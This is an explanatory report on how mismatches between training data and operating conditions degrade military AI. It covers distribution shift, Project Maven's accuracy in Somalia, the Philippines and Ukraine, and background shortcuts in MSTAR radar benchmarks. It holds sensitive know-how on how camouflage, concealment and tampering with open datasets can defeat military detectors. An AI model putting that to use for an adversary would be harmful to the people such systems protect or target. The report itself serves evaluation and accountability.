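# Training data and operating conditions in national security AI: how mismatches cause failure, how they are detected, and what shows that a system fits its use

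## What it means for training data to represent the conditions of use

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Operating conditions are the places, sensors, people, languages, opponents and tasks involved when the system is in use. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and border services use such models to pick out vehicles in drone video, match faces, translate intercepted speech and sort reports. Many of these models were trained on photographs and text that companies or universities had collected for other purposes. When those data differ from operating conditions, a system can fail in use even though its test scores look good. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift, meaning that the data in use have a different statistical make-up from the training or test data.

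### What a test score measures

In supervised learning, the usual way to build a classifier, each training example pairs an input x, such as an image, with the correct answer y, such as "tank" or "lorry". The model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values. Training software runs the examples through the function, measures how far its answers are from the correct ones, adjusts the values to reduce the error, and repeats. This process reduces the average error over the training set. A condition that supplies 1% of the examples has 1% of the weight in that average, and a condition missing from the examples has none. Nothing in the procedure steers the model towards the features that a person would use. If every tank in the photographs stands on sand and every lorry on tarmac, the model can reduce the error as effectively by using the colour of the ground as by using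 the turret.

Developers usually shuffle one collection of examples and split it into a training set and a test set, which they keep out of training and use to check the trained model. Like an opinion poll, the test score estimates an average over the population from which the sample came. A larger test set makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate still applies only to that population. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that "representative" here means representative of the original collection, which may not resemble anything outside it. They quote the statistician David Hand, who called the assumption that future cases follow the same distribution "perhaps more often incorrect than correct".

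A random split can also hide a defect by leaving the same artefact in both the training and test data, so that a model which depends on the artefact passes (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). Quite different models can also pass the same test. Novak (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications*, a white paper for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, recounts an experiment in which Google researchers produced fifty versions of one image-recognition model by the same process. All fifty did well on the ordinary test, so a buyer could not have used it to choose between them. Their results on stress tests varied widely, and some versions that coped with pixelated images did badly on high-contrast ones.

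### Three kinds of shift

Write P_train(x, y) for the probability that input x turns up together with correct answer y in the training data, and P_use(x, y) for the same probability in use. The mismatch is then

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y).

A joint probability of this sort splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y),

where P(y | x) reads "the probability of answer y, given input x". The three standard kinds of shift, which Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, set out in these terms, each change one factor and hold its partner fixed.

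In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the correct answer for a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, when a vehicle detector trained on desert footage is used in snow, the images change, but a T-72 tank should still be labelled a T-72. A model that had learned the correct answer for every possible image would lose no accuracy, but real models do because they have fitted only the kinds of images in their training data. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, gives the example that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in such weather. According to Hodge and colleagues, nightfall, heavier fog than the designers expected, a camera that starts to blur and a move to another country all have the same effect.

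In label shift, the frequency of each category, P(y), changes, while the distribution of examples within each category, P(x | y), stays the same. Suppose half of the X-ray images in a baggage scanner's training set show a weapon, but only one bag in many thousands at the border crossing contains one. The weapons look the same in both places, but an ambiguous outline that justified an alarm in the training set is far more likely to be a hairdryer at the border. A model that has learned the training frequency will therefore raise too many alarms.

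In concept shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same, but the probability of each answer being correct for a given input, P(y | x), changes. For example, a model might learn from overhead images that walled compounds with a mast and several parked trucks are militia bases. If aid agencies move into the same compounds after a ceasefire, the images look the same, but the model's answer is now wrong.

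These shifts rarely occur alone. An army that moves its detector from a desert to a northern front changes the backgrounds, the mix of vehicles and perhaps the meaning of a lorry parked under trees, all at once. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Covariate shift requires examples from the new conditions. Under label shift, staff who know the new frequency can often recover much of the lost performance by raising the alarm threshold, without collecting new images. Under concept shift, training on the old examples produces wrong answers, and adding more of them makes the problem worse. Hodge and colleagues also group with label shift the appearance of a category that was absent from the training data. A classifier that can only choose among eighteen known vehicles will misidentify any new vehicle as one of them.

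### Representativeness as a relation to a use

All of these definitions compare two distributions, so a dataset cannot be representative or unrepresentative on its own. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give the example of a self-driving car trained on London data, which will perform better in London than elsewhere. The same data represent London's streets well and some other city's badly. Blanchard and Bruun use the term transfer-context bias for the harm that results when the environment of use differs from the training data, as when a threat-perception tool trained on rural data is used in a city. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, surveyed how machine-learning papers use the word "representative" and concluded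 that a sample cannot be called representative in general, only fit for a stated purpose.

The same training data can improve a model's performance in some conditions and worsen it in others. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available object detectors, trained on everyday civilian images, on 3,316 video frames from a non-public European military dataset. They then trained the detectors further on VisDrone, a public collection of civilian drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs, and tested them again. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. For the detector that did best before the extra training, the score rose from 18.7 to 25.8 on aerial footage but fell from 29.7 to 21.9 on ground-level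 footage. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that all the aerial frames came from a site in France and all the ground-level frames from one in Norway, so the change could be due to viewpoint, place, or both. In any of these cases, judging whether VisDrone is suitable training data requires specifying where the detector will be used and from what viewpoint.

Even once the use is settled, "representative" can mean two things. A sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, or it can aim for coverage, with enough of every group, however rare. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared the two on US census records. From about 156,500 Californians they drew samples of about 31,300, some as miniatures and some that deliberately favoured unusual people, and fitted models to predict income. On other Californians the miniature did better, with a mean squared error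 of 0.79 against 0.83. On the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50, by an average of 4%. The margin is small, and a census table is far simpler than battlefield video, but the result matters to an organisation that cannot choose where its next operation takes place. Data that closely match one theatre may work less well in another than data that deliberately over-sample unusual cases.

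No one can fully prove that training data match the conditions of use. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that it is impossible to demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. The conditions of a future war are such a population. Records of past operations are a poor substitute, partly because they are old and partly because they can reflect where forces chose to look. Blanchard and Bruun describe a dataset that correctly records where forces have targeted terrorist cells in a region. If those forces watched some districts more closely than others, the dataset reflects that surveillance, and a model trained on it may send the next patrol to the districts they watched most.

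A system can fail because it is used outside its intended domain or because its training data did not fully cover that domain. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain its makers had in mind, so the fault is in the decision to use the system there. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. In that case, the makers promised more than their data could support.

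### How commercial data differ from security conditions

The most obvious differences are in the sensor and the viewing angle. People take photographs at eye level, from close by, with the subject in the middle, whereas a surveillance drone looks down from a distance and a vehicle may cover a few dozen pixels. In the tests by Liezenga and colleagues, every off-the-shelf detector scored at least 58 on people who covered an area of at least 96 by 96 pixels. On small objects seen from the air, no detector scored above 10, with or without the extra drone images. (These scores use a stricter version of average precision, which requires closely fitting boxes.) Some of the overall shortfall arose because the military annotators had included a tank's gun barrel in the box around it, while the civilian-trained detectors left it out. That lowers their scores but might not matter to a crew that only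 needs to know a vehicle is there. Sensors also change over time, and the National Academies committee counts dirt on a sensor and updates to its software among the causes of a slow drift away from the training data.

Representative training data also has to cover the geography, weather and obstructions the system will encounter. According to *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), smoke, dust, foliage and bad weather make partial visibility common in defence imagery, but standard benchmarks treat it as the exception. Testing at one fixed level of obstruction cannot show whether a model's performance declines gradually or drops sharply past a threshold. Geography also includes buildings and people. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a decision-support tool that is meant to recognise protected civilian sites but has learned what a church looks like from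 Western architecture.

Training data can also fail to represent the conditions of use because soldiers try to hide, while people in commercial photographs are posing or at least not hiding. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tests a model trained on uncamouflaged vehicles with pictures of the same types under branches, netting and multi-spectral covers. The vehicles are still easy to see, but the camouflage removes the detail that distinguishes similar types, so a detector may find a howitzer and misidentify it.

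The National Academies committee lists camouflage, concealment and deception as ways to corrupt both what a system sees in use and the data it learns from, including open datasets that an adversary can tamper with in advance. Snow falls regardless of how a detector works, but an opponent who learns where the detector is weak will present that case more often. P_use, the distribution of conditions in use, then depends on the system itself, and average performance over conditions sampled beforehand does not guarantee a minimum level of performance in use.

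Training data for language models can also differ from the conditions of use. Commercial text is mostly written rather than spoken, in a few widely used languages, by people who want to be understood. An intelligence service may need to process speech in a regional dialect over a bad radio link, with nicknames for places and code words for weapons. People who seldom go online also leave little text to train on. Blanchard and Bruun point out that in relief work, a model that draws on social media or phone data may rate an area without the infrastructure to produce such data as needing less help.

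The remaining two differences, rarity and secrecy, reinforce each other. MS COCO, the dataset on which most of the detectors in the Liezenga study were trained, holds 328,000 images. The camouflage study had 360 training images, 24 for each of fifteen vehicle types, and its researchers could find no multi-spectral examples for three of the seven types in their camouflage test. Fifteen vehicle types in five terrains, four seasons, three times of day and four camera heights make 3,600 combinations, ten for every image available. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) explains that military datasets are small because events are rare and equipment is restricted, and closed because the material is sensitive. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2024) adds the cost of collection and legal limits on sharing. As a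 result, the firm that has the model often lacks the relevant data, and the ministry that has the data may not know what the model was trained on.

Now that large models learn from much of the public internet, a mismatch between training data and conditions of use matters less than it did for some tasks, though unevenly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose model that links images with text, using it without further training to sort vehicles in 289 image crops from three Ukrainian war videos. The model was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, a spread the paper attributes to video quality. The good results are evidence that civilian training can carry over, but the videos were public, so the model's training data may have included them. The results from the first and third videos alone would also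 have given a commander no reason to expect the poor result on the second.

### Two worked examples

The arithmetic behind such surprises is short. The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no actual system.

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. For each condition, multiply its share of the cases by the model's accuracy in it, then add the results. Take a model that is right 80% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in snow. On a test set that is 95% clear it scores

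0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 30% = 77.5%.

In a campaign where 60% of the images show snow, the same model scores

0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 30% = 50%.

The overall accuracy fell because the mix of weather changed, while the model's accuracy in each kind of weather stayed the same. The test mix also distorts development choices. If engineers doubled the accuracy in snow to 60%, accuracy in the campaign would rise from 50% to 68%. The test score would rise only from 77.5% to 79%, which a busy team could dismiss as noise. Evaluators can reweight results to a new mix only if they have a separate score for each condition.

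The second calculation concerns the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything that the system examines. A detector finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct:

precision = (0.90 × base rate) / (0.90 × base rate + 0.05 × (1 − base rate)).

For 10,000 objects this works out as follows.

| | Half are targets | One in a hundred is a target |
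|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 5,000 | 100 |
| Targets found | 4,500 | 90 |
| Other objects wrongly flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | about 95% | about 15% |

This is pure label shift, because the detector treats each target and each harmless object exactly as before. In the trial, nineteen flags in twenty were correct, but now more than five in six are wrong. The problem does not show up in overall accuracy, which rises from 92.5% to just under 95% because most objects are now harmless and the detector is right about most of those. To restore 95% precision at the lower base rate while still finding 90% of the targets, the engineers would have to cut the rate of false flags from one in 20 to about one in 2,100.

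### Training data, test data and input data

In the snow example, the same model scored both 77.5% and 50%, so the misleading figure came from the test data. Unrepresentative training data are a different fault. They leave the model weak in some conditions, and a test that includes those conditions will show the weakness as a low score. When the test data are unrepresentative, the score is misleading whether the model is good or bad, and a better test may show that the model was adequate all along. The two faults tend to occur together because developers so often split a single collection into training and test sets. If the collection contains no snow, neither set does, and the model can fail in snow after an excellent test result. A developer who then adds snow data only to the training set may well have fixed the model, but has no evidence of it.

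Many security systems combine a model with stored records such as maps, watch lists and lists of sites. If a record is years out of date, the output can still be wrong even when the model learned from well-chosen examples and passed a well-designed test. UNIDIR (2021) holds that the data an autonomous system collects in use must be complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with its development and testing data, and that conflict makes each of these harder to achieve. Distribution shift violates the alignment requirement, but a stale record can meet that requirement and still be inaccurate. Because it has the same format and kind of content as every other record, comparing it with the training data would show nothing unusual.

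The same event can cause concept shift or leave a database entry out of date, depending on where the system stores the old fact. For example, an aid agency may move into a compound that a militia once used as a base. If the model learned in training to associate such compounds with militias, this is concept shift, and the developers need newly labelled examples. If the system relies on a database entry that describes this compound as a base, someone has to correct the entry, because retraining the model will not change it.

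## Project Maven: image recognition moved from one war to another

Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme that began in 2017 by applying commercial image recognition to drone video. The department later used its models in places that looked very different from the footage they were trained on, including the Philippines and Ukraine, and some of the resulting accuracy figures are public. Few other military cases let outsiders compare a change in operating conditions with a change in performance. Most of the detail comes from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who wrote a magazine article about Maven in 2024 and a book in 2026. When news reports agree about Maven's accuracy, it is often because they all rely on her work.

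### Commercial methods, military pictures

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a six-person team under Marine colonel Drew Cukor to get deep learning into a combat zone within six months of receiving funds. Deep learning, already common in industry, trains many-layered networks on very large sets of examples. According to Allen (2017), outside experts had advised the department to start with a narrow problem with plenty of data, where an occasional failure would not be disastrous. The team chose video from ScanEagle, Gray Eagle and Reaper drones. A single drone produced many terabytes a day, and analysts working around the clock could study only a fraction of that footage.

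The idea for Project Maven came from consumer technology. The Bloomberg podcast *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* traces it to Will Roper, a Pentagon official struck by how well technology companies could identify objects in photographs. Early suppliers included Google and Clarifai, a New York startup that had used its software to pick out the round tiers of wedding cakes for a blog.

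These firms could reuse their network designs and training software, but they needed new images. Allen reports that people labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and that the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. It wanted that many to cover different altitudes, viewing angles, image resolutions and densities of objects. The Pentagon already had years of recorded drone video, but Manson told The Wire China that the team could not use it because it was old and would not work with current systems. Cukor's team had to persuade other units to let it collect new footage.

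The first labellers, volunteers from the armed services, were inconsistent, and some got so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial contractors then took over, with varying success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Bad labels train the model on wrong answers and also make its test scores inaccurate. For example, if one test label in ten is wrong, a model that identifies every image correctly scores only 90%.

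The team also had to decide which categories the model should learn. In one early case, Manson recounts in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Microsoft found finer distinctions too hard and settled on two classes, people and vehicles. The detail that separates a weapon from a shopping basket can be as small as three pixels. Merging categories makes the task easier and usually raises the model's score. But the programme wanted to tell men, women and children apart, and even an accurate model cannot help with that if it labels everyone "person".

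### First use and retraining in the field

In early December 2017 the team gave its first algorithms to analysts supporting drone missions against Islamic State. A week after trials began, the software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites the news site Defense One. Accounts of the deployment commonly say that accuracy started at about 60% and rose because developers updated the software in the field, but Trajectory Magazine gives only the 80% figure.

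A gain of that size within days is plausible because errors at a new site repeat. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 400 of 1,000 objects wrong, and that 250 of those errors involve the same kind of thorn bush or flat-roofed shed. Retraining that removes 200 of these errors raises accuracy from 60% to 80%. It needs few new examples because developers adjust the existing model, which already responds to edges, shadows and vehicle-like shapes. A drone that films a handful of towns with one camera also records a narrow range of conditions, so a modest amount of local video can cover most of them.

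Analysts can supply the new labels themselves. Deborah Frincke, then research director of the National Security Agency, told Breaking Defense that analysts there gave each output a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that the corrections improved the model.

Some of the rise may have had other causes. Developers can cut false alarms without retraining by raising the confidence at which the software flags an object. Consecutive video frames are also nearly identical, so if the frames used for retraining and scoring came from the same flights, much of the test would have been almost the same as the retraining data. The 80% would then be a fairly good measure of performance in those towns but a poor guide to performance in other areas. Even a real gain would be local, and retraining could worsen performance elsewhere, as it did for the detector retrained on VisDrone.

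Training on local footage was not enough in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven reached the Baledogle airbase there in the same month, after its models had trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone video. Yet *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, describes algorithms that labelled clouds as flying school buses. The review does not explain the label, but it may have been left over from civilian training, since "school bus" is a standard category in ImageNet, a public collection of web photographs.

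Analysts at Baledogle soon stopped using the software. Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the model assessed each video frame separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and that it picked up everything. At 30 frames a second, a model that finds a person in 80% of frames misses that person in about six frames every second. The same model might score nearly 100% if it were scored by person instead of by frame, because it marks almost everyone at least once. The 80% reported from the Middle East could have been scored either way.

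The team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust how the software displayed its findings, for instance by drawing a box around a person instead of a blob that might hide a weapon. Eventually an algorithm detected someone in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, which began to win over some of the sceptics. Allen, writing in the month of the first deployments, called Maven's success "frankly incredible" and reported strong praise from users. In Manson's later account, the technology stayed "extremely shonky for years after that". This account deserves more weight because it describes specific failures and comes from people who had seen how the early versions turned out.

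### Jungle, snow and tanks

According to Manson, the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This is largely covariate shift, but Manson also told The Wire China that the objects themselves were different, so the two figures don't show how much of the drop was due to the background.

Meanwhile the Maven team had begun preparing for war against other states. Breaking Defense reported a pilot project with the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice. In the summer of 2020, at the corps's base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024)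 reproduces this scene from the opening of Manson's Bloomberg article. Because the target was a single disused tank on a familiar range, the exercise tested the links between software, soldiers and launcher but was a poor test of whether the model could find tanks in general.

The corps then used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to build the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines image recognition with many other sources of intelligence. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed participants and watched one of the exercises. Developers worked in 90-day cycles tied to the exercises. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it across different conditions. The paper gives no accuracy figures. Its main performance result is that about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell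 in the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. This result measures efficiency and doesn't show how many of the system's detections were correct.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps sent staff to Europe to help set up a targeting cell. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said the AI "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". She told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models also could not tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret, so officers could not use them to assess battle damage. To fix that problem, someone had to label wrecks as a separate category, because images of snow alone would not have been enough.

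The Americans gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian armoured column on the road to Kyiv, and asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers to retrain their algorithms, in some cases overnight. Scores began to recover, though Manson does not say by how much. The column was an unusually convenient source of examples because its vehicles were lined up on an open road, but a model retrained on it could still miss a single tank under trees. According to *Point, click, destroy*, the programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to two dozen for use in Ukraine in 2021–22, and training one might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. The review does not explain the cuts, but their scale suggests that little of the earlier work carried over.

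### The figures published in 2024

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven concern tanks. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the system did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. York (2024) reports these figures in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article whose headline credits the New York Times, but attributes them to Bloomberg. Manson published them there in February 2024, after visiting the 18th Airborne Corps and seeing an unclassified demonstration. The human figure came from analysts working with the corps. It was useful because the early Maven team had no human baseline and struggled to say whether its algorithms were better or worse than people.

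The size of the test is not public. If the 60% came from 50 tanks, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 46% to 74%. With 1,000 tanks, the range would be 57% to 63%. York mentions "various types of imaging data", but not which sensors produced them or at what resolution. It is also not public whether soldiers and software examined the same images, how long the soldiers had, or how accurate they were in snow. If the soldiers' accuracy also fell sharply in snow, part of the drop from 60% to 30% would be due to harder images rather than missing training data.

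"Accuracy" is undefined as well. It could mean the share of tanks that the system found, or the share of detected vehicles that it named correctly, and neither counts false alarms in empty fields. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Over 100 square kilometres, that makes 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 real vehicles and the system found them all, fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. Such a system could still be useful, because people cannot search satellite images on this scale unaided. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. But people would still have to spend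 time checking every flag.

All of these numbers describe earlier models, which the suppliers have since retrained and replaced. Manson warned in the Democracy Now! interview that an early case does not represent today's algorithms. Her book adds figures for the Philippines and Ukraine, but nothing comparable for the current system. Her evidence on the Pacific is qualitative. Since 2023 the programme has gathered large numbers of images of Chinese vessels, and it has shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But she told The Wire China that accuracy "is not where anyone would want it to be", and that a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera.

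Official statements from 2025 and 2026 cover Maven's scale and speed, but no official accuracy figure from either year appears to be public. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September 2026 that the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify priority targets in that campaign, which included the strike on a school in Minab.

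### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

Without accuracy figures, researchers have looked at outcomes. In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published a joint analysis of US strikes in Somalia, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). It compares the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. The counts below, except deaths per strike, come from a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

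| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

About 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, since 153 strikes at the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 correspond to a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the counts are small, roughly 9 such strikes before and a little over 30 after, so the increase could be due to chance.

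Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Obama administration had already widened the grounds for strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike, with or without AI. Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and does not claim that Maven caused the increase.

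Adjusting for the number of strikes would not settle the question either. Maven was meant partly to find more targets and act on them faster, so it may have caused some of the additional strikes. Software can make each strike safer and still increase the total harm. For example, if deaths per strike halve while the number of strikes triples, total deaths rise by half.

The analysis also provides little evidence about mismatched training data. Bot Mutiny cites Manson's book for the claim that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain, and at times less than 10%. But Somalia was where those models had local footage, and The Intercept does not apply the figures to it.

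Supporters argue that Maven makes targeting more precise. A spokesperson for Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". In the most concrete example in *Point, click, destroy*, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when a shepherd walked into view, and the analyst took 40 seconds to notice him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This shows how software could prevent a death, but it is a single case, with no count of the false alarms that the same settings would produce over a month of video. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali data could hardly have shown either effect, since the rules of engagement changed at almost the same time.

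A correct detection can also lead to a wrongful strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the model detected the vehicle correctly and the mistake was to treat its occupants as enemies, which better training images of vehicles would not have prevented. After the Minab strike, Lawfare published a similar argument that the fault lay in the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, and that the military could use AI to reduce civilian harm.

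Counts of strikes and deaths can show whether harm rose or fell, and they can challenge official claims. After a strike near El Buur in April 2018, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead, its first confirmed civilian casualties in Somalia (The Intercept, 2019). Attributing harm to Maven would require a record, for each strike, of what the software flagged, what the analysts concluded and which rules applied. A US military spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific strikes. Even the basic counts are getting harder to check, because Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it reported at least 104 strikes in Somalia between January and the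 end of November 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

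## Radar target recognition: a benchmark that rewarded the wrong cues

The main benchmark for radar target recognition, a collection of radar images of military vehicles known as MSTAR, is public, so outsiders can rerun tests on it, which they cannot do for Maven's accuracy figures. Neural networks have scored about 99% on MSTAR for years, but researchers have shown that a network can reach much of that score without the vehicle in view. They have also shown that, on newer data, accuracy drops sharply when the surroundings or the viewing angle change.

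### What a radar image contains

In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a moving aircraft, drone or satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes to make an image. An echo's delay gives the distance to the object that reflected it, and the frequency change caused by the sensor's motion gives the object's position along the flight path. Combining echoes from many positions produces an image as sharp as one from an antenna far longer than an aircraft could carry. SAR is attractive for finding military vehicles because it works at night and through cloud, and metal objects stand out in its images.

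In the resulting image, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, where plates and corners reflect the pulse straight back, with a dark shadow behind it. The ground around it appears as a grainy texture that radar engineers call clutter. At MSTAR's resolution of 0.3 metres, a seven-metre tank hull is only about 23 resolution cells long.

If the vehicle turns a few degrees, different plates face the radar and the bright points move. The image also changes with the depression angle, which is how far below horizontal the radar looks. A tank 2.2 metres tall casts a radar shadow about 8.2 metres long at 15° (2.2 / tan(15°)), but only 1.3 metres long at 60°. Some pulses also bounce between the ground and the hull before they return. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that these echoes depend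 on the surface, so the same vehicle looks different on tarmac and on rough soil.

Crews also change a vehicle's radar image when they turn a turret, open a door or fit a fuel tank. The radar wavelength in MSTAR is about 3 centimetres, so even a small hatch can alter the echo. Covering ten vehicles from 360 directions, at four depression angles, on nine kinds of ground and with ten turret positions would take almost 1.3 million images, far more than anyone has recorded.

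### The MSTAR images

Sandia National Laboratory recorded the images from an aircraft in the 1990s. The standard test uses ten vehicles: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, four lighter armoured vehicles, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a lorry and a bulldozer. The radar viewed each vehicle from nearly every compass direction. Networks are trained on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17° and tested on 3,203 taken at 15°.

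The 2° difference between the two halves changes little, although using separate recordings looks stricter than randomly splitting one collection. The shadow of the 2.2-metre tank grows by about a metre. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) reports that both halves also show the same individual vehicles, in the same configuration and at the same positions on the ground. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that MSTAR covers three grassland sites but that most of the public images come from one.

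Even so, Liu and colleagues found that more than half of studies on SAR target recognition rely on MSTAR, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory still offers it for download through its Sensor Data Management System.

### How the background predicts the vehicle

Suppose the T-72 stood on tall, wet grass and the lorry on short, dry grass. Every T-72 image taken at 17° would then have slightly brighter and coarser clutter than every lorry image. As with tanks on sand and lorries on tarmac, the network can learn to use the ground instead of the hull. At 15° the vehicles are still on the same patches of grass, so the clutter still indicates the right vehicle and raises the test score. If someone moved the T-72 to the dry patch, the clutter would indicate a lorry.

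The example is invented, and the records that might explain the actual pattern are not public. But Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured its effect on the images. They computed the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground around it. The ratio differed between vehicle types, in almost the same way in the training and test images. They suggest that the height, density and water content of the vegetation could produce such differences even on flat grassland.

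The most direct test is to remove the vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, cropped the MSTAR images to 128 by 128 pixels and blanked out the central 96 by 96, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 99.1% on the whole images and 10% for guessing. The tip of a tall vehicle's shadow may reach into the frame, but shadows explain little of the result, because a smaller blank square of 64 by 64 pixels, which leaves far more of the shadow visible, raised accuracy only to 74.9%.

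The vehicle alone is also enough for a high score. Shaya cites a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing that cut out the vehicles along their outlines and still reached 97.2%. Since either the vehicle or the background can be sufficient, the 73.3% measures how much information the background holds, not how much an ordinary network uses it. Belloni and colleagues came closer to measuring use. Shaya reports that when they removed the clutter from the test images, a trained network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it scored with the vehicle hidden. Some of that fall may have come from the blanking itself, since the network had never trained on images with missing parts.

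Li and colleagues put a number on each region's contribution. They divided every image into clutter, vehicle and shadow, replaced regions with faint random noise, and recorded the network's score for the correct class with each combination of regions visible. They then calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If C is clutter, V the vehicle, S the shadow, and v(...) the score when only the listed regions are visible, the value for clutter is

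φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(C,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,V,S) − v(V,S)].

Each bracketed term is the gain from adding clutter to the regions already given to the network, and the weights average that gain over every order in which the regions could be added.

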